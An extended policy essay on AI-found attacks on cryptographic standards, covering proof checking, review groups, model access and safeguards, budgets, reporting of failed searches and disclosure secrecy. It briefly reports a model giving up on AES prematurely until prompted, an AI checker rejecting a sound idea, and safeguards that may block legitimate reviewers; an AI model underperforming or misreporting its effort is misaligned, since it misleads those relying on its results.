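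Acting on the claim at once would have done far more harm than waiting eight days. NIST was four months from publishing ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and had not yet chosen HQC as a backup for key establishment. Stopping work on the lattice standards would have left it with no replacement ready for ML-KEM, and kept users longer on schemes that quantum computers are known to threaten. Waiting did almost no harm, because nobody could have used the attack even if it had been right. There would be much less time to check a claimed attack on a deployed standard if ordinary computers could run it.

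Reviewers had also been lucky to need only eight days. In 2016 Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem, and Oded Regev found the mistake in it in about a day. But Aaronson noted that proposed algorithms for ordinary computers have often taken weeks or months to judge, and the AES result took a month to check even with experiments.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

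If Chen had written his proof in Lean, Lean would have rejected the faulty ninth step before anyone else had to read the paper. Anthropic supplied Lean proofs with its lattice papers in November 2026, so reviewers could concentrate on what the theorems meant.

Lean checks only the theorem typed into it, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a simple example. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because whole numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but it accepts the statement itself without an error. A more subtle mistake could leave a statement that is provable but much weaker than the author intended.

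In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result was a claimed resolution of a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it had.

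Comparing the two statements can take a long time. Experts have checked the definitions in Lean's main library, but it lacks many that advanced results need. Xena describes one recent theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and says nobody is known to have checked them all. Cryptographic theorems about lattices may need fewer definitions, but someone still has to read those of the lattice, the attacker's computer and what counts as success.

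Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Independent reviewers should not normally have to borrow equipment from the company whose claim they are reviewing. Lean has also had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof, though such bugs seem a much smaller risk than a mistaken statement.

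In cryptography, the gap between the theorem and a real standard often matters more than any of this. Richard DeMillo, a longtime critic of formal verification, points out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a formally correct proof need not match every published claim. His post links to a list of departures that Anthropic published alongside its own lattice proofs. He adds that a theorem about ever-larger lattices does not imply an attack that anyone could carry out.

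Chen's theorem illustrates the second point. It stated that the running time grew only polynomially but gave neither the exponent nor the constants, so Smart could not tell how much computing resources an attack would need. Even if Lean had confirmed every line of the proof, Smart would still have had to do the same analysis. CIRG likewise had to estimate separately the computing resources needed for Anthropic's attack.

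Proof checking also doesn't test whether a theorem's assumptions are true. An author could have written all four assumptions behind the mistaken June attack on HAWK into a Lean theorem as conditions, and Lean would have accepted a valid proof that, if they held, the attack was fast. Saarinen's experiments showed that one of them did not hold. Proof checking and experiments therefore catch different mistakes, and reviewers need both.

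### A review group for new attacks

In April 2024 the discussion took place on a mailing list, a personal blog and a chat server, and nobody was responsible for telling the public what to believe. At the end of November 2026, a group of cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), partly to address this. CIRG says it reviews advances in cryptanalysis and advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience.

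The group began with 21 members from universities and companies in North America, Europe and Asia, all serving in a personal capacity. They include Aggarwal, Matthew Green and Christopher Peikert. Several are leading specialists in lattices, which suited the group's first case. The group would probably need outside help with an attack on a cipher such as AES.

The group appeared during a weekend of rumors that AI laboratories had made a major cryptographic discovery. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that the group had not said whether its work was connected to the rumors. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* found no established link either. The next day, 30 November, the group published its assessment of Anthropic's lattice results. Several members had received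 those results on 16 November, so they were very likely at least part of the reason the group formed.

Two weeks was fast for assessing a result this difficult. The Lean proofs must have helped, as did the AI models members used to estimate the resources an attack would require. But this was only an initial assessment, and Ryan (2026) expected in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it would take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards.

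Otto noted that CIRG's website did not explain how it chooses cases, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent and not an Anthropic body. No member lists an AI laboratory as an affiliation. Still, the group can review an unpublished result only if the laboratory that produced it shares it, and a laboratory that disliked one assessment could take its next result elsewhere.

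Members may also have conflicts of interest. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and he is one of four members who list an affiliation with a company or investment firm. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the people best able to judge an attack on a lattice scheme have often designed such schemes themselves. The usual remedy is for members to declare their interests and step aside from some decisions. Cryptocurrency traders could also make a lot of money from advance knowledge of a break, so early access needs rules about trading as well as secrecy.

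Secrets were hard to keep in November. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who was not a CIRG member but had also been briefed, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the lattice paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Another person used AI models to guess titles until one matched. Meanwhile, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had to respond to rumors of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumors spread, since it posed no imminent threat. For such a result, a few extra days of private checking probably caused more alarm than they prevented.

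### More claims than readers

Bad claims could also cause human reviewers to fall behind. The clearest evidence comes from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review. Its submissions doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions and almost 9,000 requests for support (Avasthi, 2026). In October the server limited each person to two submissions a month, but it still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

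Comparable figures don't seem to exist for pqc-forum or for the archive where cryptographers post their papers, so it isn't clear that they face the same flood. They could, though, because anyone can ask a model to attack a NIST candidate and may get a convincing paper about an attack that doesn't work.

A monthly limit would work poorly for a standards body, because its purpose is to receive attacks and one productive group might have several good ones. Avasthi objects that arXiv's limit makes the pace of published science depend on how much time its volunteers have, and the same objection would apply here. A penalty for carelessness seems more promising. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, such as citations to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. NIST could adopt a similar rule for its forum without limiting submissions from people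 who check their work.

### Rules a standards body could adopt

Requiring running code wherever possible would probably save reviewers the most time. NIST already requires working code from design teams, and AI has made it much easier for attackers to supply it too. An attack that needs too much computation to run at full size should come with a program that breaks a smaller version, and measurements of how the computation grows with size. The rule needs an exception for purely theoretical results, because neither Chen's claim nor Anthropic's lattice attack could have met it.

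For those results, NIST could ask for a machine-checked proof of the main theorem, with a short, human-readable statement, a list of every assumption and a separate estimate of the computing resources needed to attack each standard. Rejecting a volunteer's attack for lacking a Lean proof would be unreasonable, since writing one can take longer than finding the attack. NIST could instead review claims with proofs first, or offer to have an AI system write the missing proof.

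A public triage scale would tell users how seriously to take a claim while reviewers work on it. It might look like this:

| Status | Evidence | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | a written claim | change nothing |
| Under review | specialists have found no error so far, or a reduced version runs | change nothing, but find out where the scheme is in use |
| Confirmed, not practical | a checked argument, with a cost far beyond reach | follow new advice on key sizes |
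| Confirmed and practical | recovered keys at full size | replace the scheme |

Chen's claim would never have gone past the second status, and Anthropic's lattice attack would have reached the third. The scale works less well for an unchecked claim that a deployed standard can be broken with little computation, because users might have to prepare before anyone had confirmed it. Even then, hasty changes are risky. Ryan advised users of the lattice standards to do nothing in response to Anthropic's paper, because they were more likely to expose data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry.

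Someone has to assign the status. NIST could name two or three responders for each family of schemes and promise an acknowledgment within, say, two working days. On 1 December 2026, the day after Anthropic published its lattice results, NIST had said nothing about them. It had good reason not to give a verdict so soon, but even "we are checking this, and you need not change anything" would have helped. CIRG could supply some of the responders, but it cannot direct the software vendors, network operators and authorities that certify websites, who would also have to act if a break were practical.

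Responders would need to be available at short notice, which is a strong argument for paying them. Checking someone else's attack is also slow and usually earns less credit than finding one. The standards body should pay responders, not the laboratory whose result they are judging. At an assumed $150 an hour, 300 hours of checking would cost $45,000, nearly half of what Anthropic spent on running the model to find the AES attack. If models become cheaper and checking doesn't, confirming an attack will eventually cost more than finding it.

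AI could do some of the checking. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it was based on, and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The second agent's work led to corrections, and the comparison found many differences in wording and scope but no mathematical error. People are reluctant to do this kind of tedious reading. However, Google DeepMind warns in *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, that people need to verify whether each formal statement matches the original.

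An AI checker can also reject a sound idea or accept a faulty argument. During the work on HAWK, one of Anthropic's agents rejected the idea that led to the successful attack. A checker built on the same model as the finder may accept the finder's faulty arguments, so a standards body should use a different model and instruct it to look for errors.

Suppose NIST receives 200 claims in a year and 20 are real. An AI checker that rejects 90% of the false claims and 5% of the real ones would pass 18 false claims and 19 real ones. People would have 37 claims to check instead of 200, but the checker would reject one real attack without human review. NIST could reduce that risk by letting anyone whose claim is rejected appeal by submitting a machine-checked proof or recovering a newly generated key.

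## Who can afford to attack the candidates?

The attack on Rainbow took a weekend on a laptop, and the attack on SIKE took an hour on a single processor core. Both mainly required expertise. An attacker who relies on AI needs less expertise, but needs money for computing, access to a capable model, and permission from the model's maker to use it for cryptanalysis. Many people have only one or two of these. A bank could pay for a long search but might not get access to the strongest model. If a professor subscribes to that model, its safeguards may still block the work.

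### Money, models and permission

Anthropic puts the cost of finding the HAWK and AES attacks at about $100,000 each. For AES, the model generated about a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Few university groups could spend $100,000 on one scheme, especially when the search may well find nothing. The people who can pay therefore choose the targets, and their reasons may have little to do with which candidate most needs attention.

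Money also affects how much designers know about their schemes' flaws when they submit. A team with a wealthy sponsor can search for flaws and repair them in private, while a team without one may first learn of a flaw when someone posts an attack during the competition. If the scheme needs repair at that stage, it may be set back a round or eliminated, even if its underlying idea was better than the wealthier team's.

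Access is a separate problem, because the strongest models may not be for sale. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December came from tests of unreleased models, so a designer who has tried every commercial model still can't tell what a laboratory's next one will find. Companies also limit what some customers can do with released models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave full access to the cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a small group responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, and would not name the other members. Academics who review signature schemes may not qualify for such a group.

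Governments can restrict access too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline days later, after a US order restricted its use by foreign nationals, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The order also covered Mythos 5, but the government soon let a small group of defenders use that model again. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, and released the GPT-5.6 models publicly in July.

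Restricting access to AI models by nationality would fit badly with NIST's international competitions. The National Academies' *Computer Security Division* (2025) notes that Europeans submitted the designs that became AES and SHA-3. If a similar order took effect late in a round, US reviewers could attack a European scheme with a model that its designers weren't allowed to use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that advanced AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a "narrow few" increasingly decide who may use it, on terms that others cannot see.

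Reviewers who have the money and a capable model may still be blocked by the model's safeguards. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". Read literally, this doesn't cover candidates, which aren't widely used, but the line is hard to draw in practice because a candidate can rely on cryptography that is. FAEST, one of the eight remaining signature candidates, relies on AES, so anyone who studies its foundations has to ask how AES might fail. A safeguard that blocks attacks on AES could easily block that question too.

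A safeguard also has trouble distinguishing a designer from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a program may want to repair them or exploit them. A request to break a signature scheme is ambiguous in the same way. If the model refuses, honest designers can't use it to test their scheme before submitting, but a well-equipped attacker can run the same test later with a different model.

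The laboratories' own researchers face restrictions as well. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The report does not specify whether the pauses cover work on the candidates. If they do, the organizations best able to attack the remaining signature schemes have stopped for now, with the third round about seven months old.

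### What trusted-access programs offer

Both companies let some verified users work with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, and must show government identification. Universities and other organizations can apply for the higher tiers, which cover offensive work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, so applying would be a small burden for many cryptographers.

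It is less clear what a cryptographer would gain. None of the tiers mentions cryptanalysis, and the evidence Anthropic requests for offensive work, such as penetration-testing certificates or credit for reporting software bugs, suits security firms much better than mathematicians. By default, approval covers work on the applicant's own products, independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure. That seems to include a team testing its own signature scheme, but it might not include a rival attacking that scheme. A reviewer hired by NIST might need separate approval, since the work would be for a client.

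The program's other terms could also discourage reviewers. Anthropic keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, unless their organization has an exemption. Cryptanalysts usually keep unfinished attacks private, and some will hesitate to share one with a company whose own researchers attack the same schemes. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies, and it warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work. These terms date from October, two months before the joint statement, so it isn't clear whether the new safeguards will apply to approved users.

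OpenAI's program, announced in February 2026, also starts with identity checks and has an invitation-only level for researchers who need more capable or permissive models. OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits alongside it, but these are for teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Someone who has spent a career on lattices could easily lack such a record.

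It would help if the companies made a small change to their terms, letting verified reviewers attack anything on NIST's published list of current candidates and explicitly allowing them to publish the results. The companies would still have to decide what to do when an attack on a candidate became relevant to a deployed standard. But reviewers would know before they started what they were allowed to do, which the present terms don't make clear.

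### A budget for eight candidates

Suppose NIST wanted ten substantial AI searches of each of the eight remaining signature candidates. At $100,000 a search, the 80 searches would cost $8 million, or $4 million a year over a two-year round.

According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress gave the agency $88.0 million for cybersecurity and privacy in 2026. Cryptography has no separate budget line and shares that money with work such as risk management, digital identity and training. The searches would cost about $4 million, or 4.5% of the total. For 2027, the administration has asked for only $85.0 million, which is $4.5 million less than NIST would need to keep up with inflation. Under that request, NIST would have to fund the searches while also absorbing a cut of about the same size after inflation.

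A university group could not afford ten searches of a single candidate, which would cost $1 million. Its grant might be $600,000 over three years, enough for a couple of doctoral students and part of a professor's salary. Even one search would use half of a year's funding, and the group would have to justify to its funder spending that much on a search that would probably find no attack.

The $8 million figure is too low in some respects because it is based on successful searches, which ended once the model had an attack. A search that finds nothing has no natural end, so someone has to decide when to give up. The budget would pay for 80 attempts, which may not all produce attacks.

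It also leaves out checking the results. If each search produced one claim that took 300 hours to check, the checking would take 24,000 hours in total. That would add $3.6 million at the $150 an hour assumed earlier and occupy six people full time for two years. Finding those people may be harder than finding the money. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left.

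In other respects the estimate is too high. Four of the eight candidates are relatives of UOV, so a search of one would do some of the work for the other three. NIST could also begin with short, inexpensive searches and extend only those that turned up something interesting. Most importantly, the price of a given amount of AI work is likely to fall during the round. Nobody knows how fast, but the effect is easy to illustrate:

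| Invented scenario | 80 searches | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price, no checking | $8.0 million | none | $8.0 million |
| Published price, with checking | $8.0 million | $3.6 million | $11.6 million |
| Price halves after the first year | $6.0 million | $3.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Price is a tenth of today's throughout | $0.8 million | $3.6 million | $4.4 million |

In the last scenario, people account for more than four fifths of the cost. A standards body that budgeted only for computing would soon have more claimed attacks than it could pay people to check. Lower prices may not reduce total spending on models, since reviewers might run longer searches.

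### Cheap for a state, and soon for many others

$100,000 is a tiny sum for an intelligence agency. A 2015 article archived on the BreachExchange mailing list reports, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA was spending $79.7 million on building a quantum computer to break cryptography, enough for nearly 800 searches at Anthropic's price. Schneier's *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* quotes another leaked document that mentions investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier doubted that the agency could defeat the mathematics and worried more about badly made products. AI makes his confidence in the mathematics harder to justify, although it may still prove right.

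A state has an unusual incentive to attack candidates, because if it finds a flaw and keeps it secret, it can read or forge other people's data for years once the scheme becomes a standard. Public reviewers don't have to outspend every intelligence agency, because they share their results, while an agency must find each flaw for itself. But if no public reviewer can afford to search a candidate seriously for flaws, NIST may approve a scheme that only its users' adversaries have examined properly.

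Cost may matter less than this suggests, because expertise was always scarce and AI also reduces the need for it, as the work on HAWK showed. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to generate and test ideas before a person reviewed them. This one-person project reports failures in eight published constructions. One was an electronic voting scheme that failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted, which left them open to bribery and coercion.

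Naskrecki places each failure one level above the scheme's hard problem, meaning that the designers mostly made mistakes in what they built on top of it. Such mistakes are most likely to survive in schemes that few people have read closely, so inexpensive AI searches could do the most good for the candidates that volunteers neglect. The project is much weaker evidence that one person with a modest budget could damage UOV or another heavily studied design.

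Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, could spread these abilities further. At the time of the test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored close to ordinary commercial models on CryptanalysisBench and well behind Mythos 5, the best commercial model. These scores suggest how far open-weight models lag, but they don't show how many months GLM-5.2 would need to catch up.

A company's safeguards don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. According to Defense One (2026), the White House told developers in August that its testing program would not cover such models either. Safeguards on the strongest commercial models can therefore delay attackers only until open-weight models catch up, but they immediately restrict reviewers who follow the rules. This is a good reason to make exceptions for reviewers early, since an exception will be worth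 very little after that.

### Paying for public attacks

Soghoian writes that encryption depends on "volunteers and underfunded labs". Governments and companies could pay for more cryptanalysis in several ways, and each would help different people.

A government could give reviewers time on publicly funded computers and set aside a minimum amount for every candidate. Reviewers could run open-weight models there without asking a company's permission or leaving their unfinished ideas on its servers, but those models are weaker than the best closed ones. The budget would also have to pay for people, as the table above shows.

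Such money should go to reviewers who are independent of both the NSA and the AI companies, because an agency that can't attack schemes itself, or pay someone independent to do so, has to trust whoever can. Lawfare's *On NSA's Subversion of NIST's Algorithm* describes the drawbacks of NIST's technical reliance on the NSA. In the 1990s, NIST adopted the NSA's choice of signature standard rather than industry's.

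AI companies could donate model credits for a particular competition. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for software security, which is more than the $8 million total in the example, and credits cost a company less than their list price. They would be most useful to designers before the submission deadline, when a flaw is easiest to fix. But credits are little use to someone whose requests the model blocks, so they would have to come with permission to attack the named schemes. NIST should decide who receives them, because otherwise the companies would still be choosing the targets.

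A sponsor pays a bounty only if someone breaks the candidate, so the attacker bears the whole risk of failure. If a search costs $100,000 and one in ten succeeds, an attacker needs a prize of more than $1 million to expect a profit. Unlike large companies, most academics can't take that gamble. A prize would also attract speculative claims from people who had spent very little, and someone would have to check each one. Bounties look more useful for smaller goals, such as recovering a key from a reduced version of a scheme, where a program can confirm the winner. They would become more attractive for full schemes if searches became much cheaper.

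**Attack duties.** A government could require laboratories with sufficiently capable models to search every candidate for attacks before each NIST decision. This is the only one of the four remedies that would reliably bring unreleased models into the review. NIST couldn't impose the duty because it has no power to regulate AI companies, and a US law might not reach laboratories abroad. The quality of the searches would also be hard to enforce, because a company could run a half-hearted search and truthfully report that it had found nothing. For now, a duty would also conflict with the reported pauses, since one part of the US government would be demanding work that another had asked the companies to stop. A voluntary agreement between NIST and a few laboratories seems more realistic.

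None of these measures would be enough alone. Publicly funding a basic search for attacks on every candidate, and giving the reviewers who carry it out credits and permission, would probably do the most to reduce differences in how thoroughly candidates are examined.

### Reporting searches that find nothing

CIRG has asked AI laboratories to report their failed searches as well as their successful ones, and it wants these reports to be part of a broader investment in cryptanalysis. The reports would cost little compared with the searches, and they would save other reviewers from paying to repeat the same work.

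Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the model's attack on seven-round AES may matter less than its failure to find anything stronger. That failure is encouraging, but Anthropic had directed the model at seven rounds and wanted something it could publish. The failure would be better evidence of AES's security if the company had tried as hard to attack all ten rounds.

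The same project shows how easily a failed search can mislead. The model gave up on AES in its early runs and made progress only after a researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. If Anthropic had stopped after those early runs, it could have honestly reported that AES had resisted attack, and readers could not have known how little the model had tried.

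Besides the outcome and the cost, a useful report should therefore give the exact version of the scheme, the model, any active safeguards, the number and length of the runs, and the expertise of the people directing them. It should also list the approaches tried and explain what stopped each one. Naskrecki offers a partial example. That project's agents kept code, controls and run records, and the paper describes three targets that yielded no attack as well as the eight that did. It also explains which narrower guarantees still hold for those three.

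NIST would then need a way to compare reports from different laboratories. One method is to give each laboratory a few altered schemes with hidden flaws, mixed in with the real candidates, and require the same effort on all of them. Two invented reports on the same candidate show why this matters:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on models | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Version searched | last year's | current |
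| Approaches followed to a clear obstacle | 2 | 9 |
| Hidden flaws found in altered schemes | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Attack on the candidate | none | none |

Laboratory B's failure to break the current scheme is better evidence of the scheme's strength than Laboratory A's failure, even though Laboratory A spent five times as much. Five altered schemes are too few for a precise comparison, and a laboratory that finds artificial flaws may still miss natural ones. Even so, the test would reveal when a search had little chance of finding anything.

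Laboratories and designers could game the reports in several ways. A company could inflate its spending by repeating near-identical runs, or try hard only on the altered schemes if it could recognize them. It could abandon searches that were going badly and report only the impressive ones. A design team could commission five searches and publish only the one that found nothing. A laboratory that found a promising lead might list the scheme as having resisted attack and save the lead for a later paper or a customer.

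Medical researchers responded to a similar problem, unpublished trials, by registering trials before they began. NIST could likewise have laboratories register the scheme, the model and the planned budget before each search, so that everyone could see which searches went unreported. It could also assign some targets at random, so that laboratories couldn't avoid the difficult ones, and have an independent reviewer compare a sample of reports with the original logs.

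Companies may resist handing over logs, which can reveal a lot about how their models work. Detailed reports also carry a security risk, because an approach that almost worked is a good starting point for the next attacker. For a candidate, providing that starting point is mostly a benefit, since the next attacker is likely to be another reviewer and no real system should depend on the scheme yet. For a deployed standard, the public report might have to be limited to the effort spent and the outcome, with promising approaches shared only with a smaller group.

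## When should a break be kept quiet, and who should decide?

A laboratory that finds an attack on a deployed standard must decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Others who find attacks face the same choice, but they differ widely in what they gain by disclosing them or staying silent.

### Who gains from silence

Academic cryptographers usually want to publish, because credit goes to whoever publishes first. Mureau and Pellet-Mary lost priority for their attack on HAWK because they posted it two days after Anthropic posted its own. An academic who waits a year for users to replace a scheme before publishing takes the same risk. But people who find a break may also have a financial reason to keep it secret. Exploit brokers have publicly offered more than $2 million for a way to take over a phone unnoticed, and some buyers would presumably pay much more for a practical break of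 a widely used standard.

Rival designers have an even stronger motive to publish an attack on a competitor's scheme, though they may wait until just before NIST decides, when the other team has no time for repairs. If the attack also damages their own scheme, they may prefer to keep it quiet.

An AI company can advertise its model at little risk by publishing an attack on a candidate standard. Publishing an attack on a deployed standard is better advertising, but it could harm the company's customers and anger a government that can delay the company's next release. The company also relies on the same cryptography as everyone else, so it can use a period of secrecy to protect itself first. Anthropic and OpenAI have urged everyone to switch along with them, but they know which of their own systems most urgently need to switch, while other organizations have to guess.

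An intelligence agency can gain a great deal by keeping a break secret, since it can read messages for years without leaving a trace. Criminals won't publish either, though a run of forged payments would soon make investigators suspicious. Those most inclined to misuse a flaw are therefore the least likely to report it, so disclosure rules mostly constrain people who were willing to disclose anyway.

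### Why mathematics has no quick patch

Someone who finds an attack on a candidate standard can normally publish it right away, but should first check that nobody has adopted the candidate early, as some users did with SIKE, and that the attack doesn't also work on a deployed standard.

When someone finds a flaw in a deployed program, the vendor can send users a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. A flaw in a standard's mathematics is present in every correct implementation, so both ends of each connection have to switch to a different scheme, which no vendor can arrange alone.

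Some devices can't switch at all. NSA (2026) guidance singles out firmware signatures, which devices use to check that their built-in software is genuine, and the hardware that performs the check. These may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment. For messages that an adversary has already recorded, delaying disclosure helps only by giving their contents time to become less sensitive.

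Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands have faced this problem twice. In 2008 they broke the cipher in MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transit cards and building passes. The manufacturer sued to stop their paper, but a Dutch court refused to block it, partly because it blamed the damage on the chip's defects. The paper appeared about seven months after the first warnings, which was far too soon for operators to replace every card. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to block a paper they had written with a colleague in Birmingham about the cipher in many car immobilizers. That paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed, but the delay had not helped most of the cars already on the road.

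Early publication worked better for SHA-1, a hash function. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published a way to find two inputs with the same hash in about 2^69 operations, rather than the expected 2^80. That was still too much computation for anyone to carry out at the time. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first such pair in 2017 and held back their code for another 90 days. Users had twelve years' warning, and browser makers needed nearly all of that time to stop relying on SHA-1.

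The best time to publish a break is therefore while it is still too expensive to use. But people made most of the improvements to the SHA-1 attack, and the work took them years. If AI can turn a theoretical break into a practical one within months, early publication would give users much less time to respond and might help attackers more than it helps users.

### The undisclosed findings of late 2026

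Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private conversations to the summer without naming sources. He reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. By his account, they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

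The administration then asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. The Reuters report carried by Geo News also relies on anonymous sources for the pauses, which it dates to October at Anthropic and November at Google. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the New York Times also relied on anonymous sources when it reported that the NSA wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

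Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed these requests. The pauses, whatever they covered, did not stop all publication. Anthropic released its lattice papers on 30 November after showing them to the government and CIRG.

On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed this advice in a statement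 published by Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The agencies had not made clear whether they meant the lattice papers, which were then two days old. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from those papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA".

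NIST (2026) issued its own short statement that evening, calling for a new look at earlier projections. According to Soghoian, these projections estimate how long the older schemes will remain adequate.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries separately. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, said the NIST post-quantum standards do not share them, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Even the dates could be sensitive, because they would show how long one company's secret lasted before the other found something similar.

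Reuters reported the NSA's proposed rules a day later. A first look at significant findings would extend what the companies had already done voluntarily. Security clearances would be a bigger change, because the government often requires them for sensitive contract work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One Reuters source said that some cryptographers from outside the United States could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. The companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff.

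Silence about the details led people to guess. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare posted, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Others tried to work out the answer from the wording of official guidance. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the price of bitcoin still fell sharply. Wrong guesses lead people to replace the wrong systems first, and even a correct guess does harm because it tells attackers what the secrecy was meant to hide.

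### Secrets that shaped trust in the NSA

IBM designed DES, the US encryption standard before AES, in the 1970s with help from the NSA. The designers would not explain how they had chosen the cipher's central tables, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which traces how a chosen difference between two messages affects their encrypted forms. The technique seriously weakened several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

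In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why. The team had known about the technique since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed a powerful attack on other ciphers.

The secret therefore protected users of DES for about sixteen years while leaving other designers exposed. The Japanese team behind FEAL, a cipher published in 1987, could not defend it against an attack they had never heard of, and it was quickly broken. The NSA also weakened DES by pressing for a shorter key. A declassified agency history records that the NSA wanted 48 bits where IBM had planned 64, and that they settled on 56. By 1998 a civil liberties group could build a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. For two decades, outsiders could not tell which part of the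 cipher the agency had strengthened and which it had weakened.

The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with researchers. The study group that followed recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

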